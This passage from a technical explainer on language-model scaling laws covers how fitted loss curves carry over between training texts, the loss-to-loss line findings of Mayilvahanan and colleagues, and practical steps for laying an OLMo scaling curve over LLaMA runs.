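This is the coupled law of Videau and colleagues with the exponent on D set to 1. Converting to another text multiplies both α and β by κ, and K rescales A and B. These changes only rescale the sum in the brackets, so the same model size still minimizes it on a fixed budget. If the rule holds, changing the training text doesn't change the best token-to-parameter ratio.

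Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted both laws separately to each of the six collections, so their fits allow a check on this. The table uses their published coefficients. The size and data terms come from the additive law, for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and the last two columns give the best ratio for a model of that size.

| Training text | E | Size term | Data term | Best ratio, additive law | Best ratio, coupled law |
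|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 2.15 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 15 | 12 |
| SlimPajama (mixed) | 2.01 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 12 | 13 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.00 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 10 | 11 |
| SmolLM Corpus (mixed) | 1.55 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 16 | 12 |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics) | 1.33 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 28 | 14 |
| StarCoder | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 26 | 15 |

The training text affects E most, with a difference of 1.3 nats between code and web pages. The size and data terms are nearly the same for the four general collections and roughly half as large for mathematics and code. Part of this variation may again come from units, since the same tokenizer averages a different number of characters per token on code than on English.

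The coupled law puts the best ratio between 11 and 15 for all six, which supports the claim that text hardly changes it. The additive law gives a range of 10 to 28, which is clearly weaker evidence for a constant ratio, although these values could be off by as much as half because the published exponents have only two decimals. Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that the result may fail for other pairs of texts.

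The rule needs few runs on the new text. A law converted using 88 models trained on one collection and eight on another had an average R² of 0.986 to 0.991 across the new collection's 88 models, compared with 0.987 to 0.992 for a law fitted to all 88 and 0.450 to 0.975 for one fitted to the eight alone. This method takes less compute and is better tested than borrowing a few coefficients from another family, but it works only if the architecture and training recipe stay the same.

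### What sets the loss-to-loss line

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked which choices change such a relation. They compared one model's losses on two texts, rather than the pairs above. They plotted one loss against the other for many checkpoints and called the resulting curve a line. They then changed one part of the training recipe, trained again and checked whether the new models fell on the same line.

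The study used over 6,000 checkpoints, from its own models and from published ones. Its main models were a LLaMA with 417 million parameters and a Mamba with 420 million. Mamba is a state-space model, which processes text by updating a running summary instead of using attention. The training runs used three text collections and two tokenizers, and varied in model size, passage length, learning rate, weight decay and learning-rate schedule.

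Changing the training text moved the fitted line a lot, and changing the tokenizer moved it moderately. Even two nearly identical tokenizers gave different lines when only one added markers at the start and end of each text. LLaMA and Mamba models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer fell on almost the same line, and the remaining settings made no visible difference.

The evidence is limited because Mayilvahanan and colleagues could not train every combination and judged the shifts mainly by comparing plotted curves. Changing the tokenizer also changes the units of both losses, which may explain part of the shift between tokenizers. But LLaMA and Mamba had similar curves across several texts and tokenizers.

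### The same line at different model sizes

Architecture hardly affects the loss-to-loss line here, even though the fitted scaling laws of different architectures can differ. The line shows which pairs of losses occur together. It contains neither N nor D, so it doesn't show how large a model must be to reach those losses.

Suppose family Q needs 1.5 times as many parameters as family P for the same loss, and that P follows the re-fitted Chinchilla law on one text. On a second text, suppose that both families have a loss of 2.0 plus 1.1 times their reducible loss on the first:

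| Model, each trained on 20 billion tokens | Loss on the first text | Loss on the second text |
|---|---|---|
| P, 1 billion parameters | 2.53 | 2.78 |
| Q, 1 billion parameters | 2.58 | 2.84 |
| Q, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.53 | 2.78 |

All three models are on the same line, but Q needs a larger model to reach each point. Q's A is 15% higher than P's, while the line's K and κ are identical. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also conclude that developers can choose an architecture for its compute efficiency without changing how losses on different texts relate.

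### Laying an OLMo curve over LLaMA runs

Before comparing the two, a developer should make these adjustments, starting with the ones that need little or no new training:

1. Measure both families on the same test text and convert the losses to bits per character. Convert the training tokens to characters too, or B will be wrong.
2. Count the parameters of both families by one rule, and recompute the compute and the ratios from the new counts.
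3. Leave out or rerun small models that trained for only a few hundred steps or spent much of the run in warm-up. Use final losses, not losses from the middle of a learning-rate schedule.
4. Check that width and depth grow by the same rule in both families, and leave out sizes with an unusual shape.
5. If the training texts differ, train about eight OLMo-style models on the LLaMA family's text and fit K, κ and the new irreducible loss.

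The eight runs should cover more than one token-to-parameter ratio. K and κ change the size and data terms together, so the converted curve keeps the OLMo family's best ratio even if that ratio is wrong for the other family. Runs at a second ratio would reveal such an error.

If the LLaMA text isn't public, the developer can fit K, κ and E directly to the LLaMA runs, but then the fit can't separate the effect of the text from that of the architecture.

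How the remaining gap between the curve and the runs varies with model size and token count suggests which coefficient still differs. A constant gap suggests a different E. A gap that shrinks as models grow, but not with more tokens, suggests a different size term, and rescaling N by a single factor may be enough to close it. A gap that shrinks with more tokens suggests a different B or β. If the effect of model size on the gap changes with token count, no change to the additive law's five coefficients will remove it.
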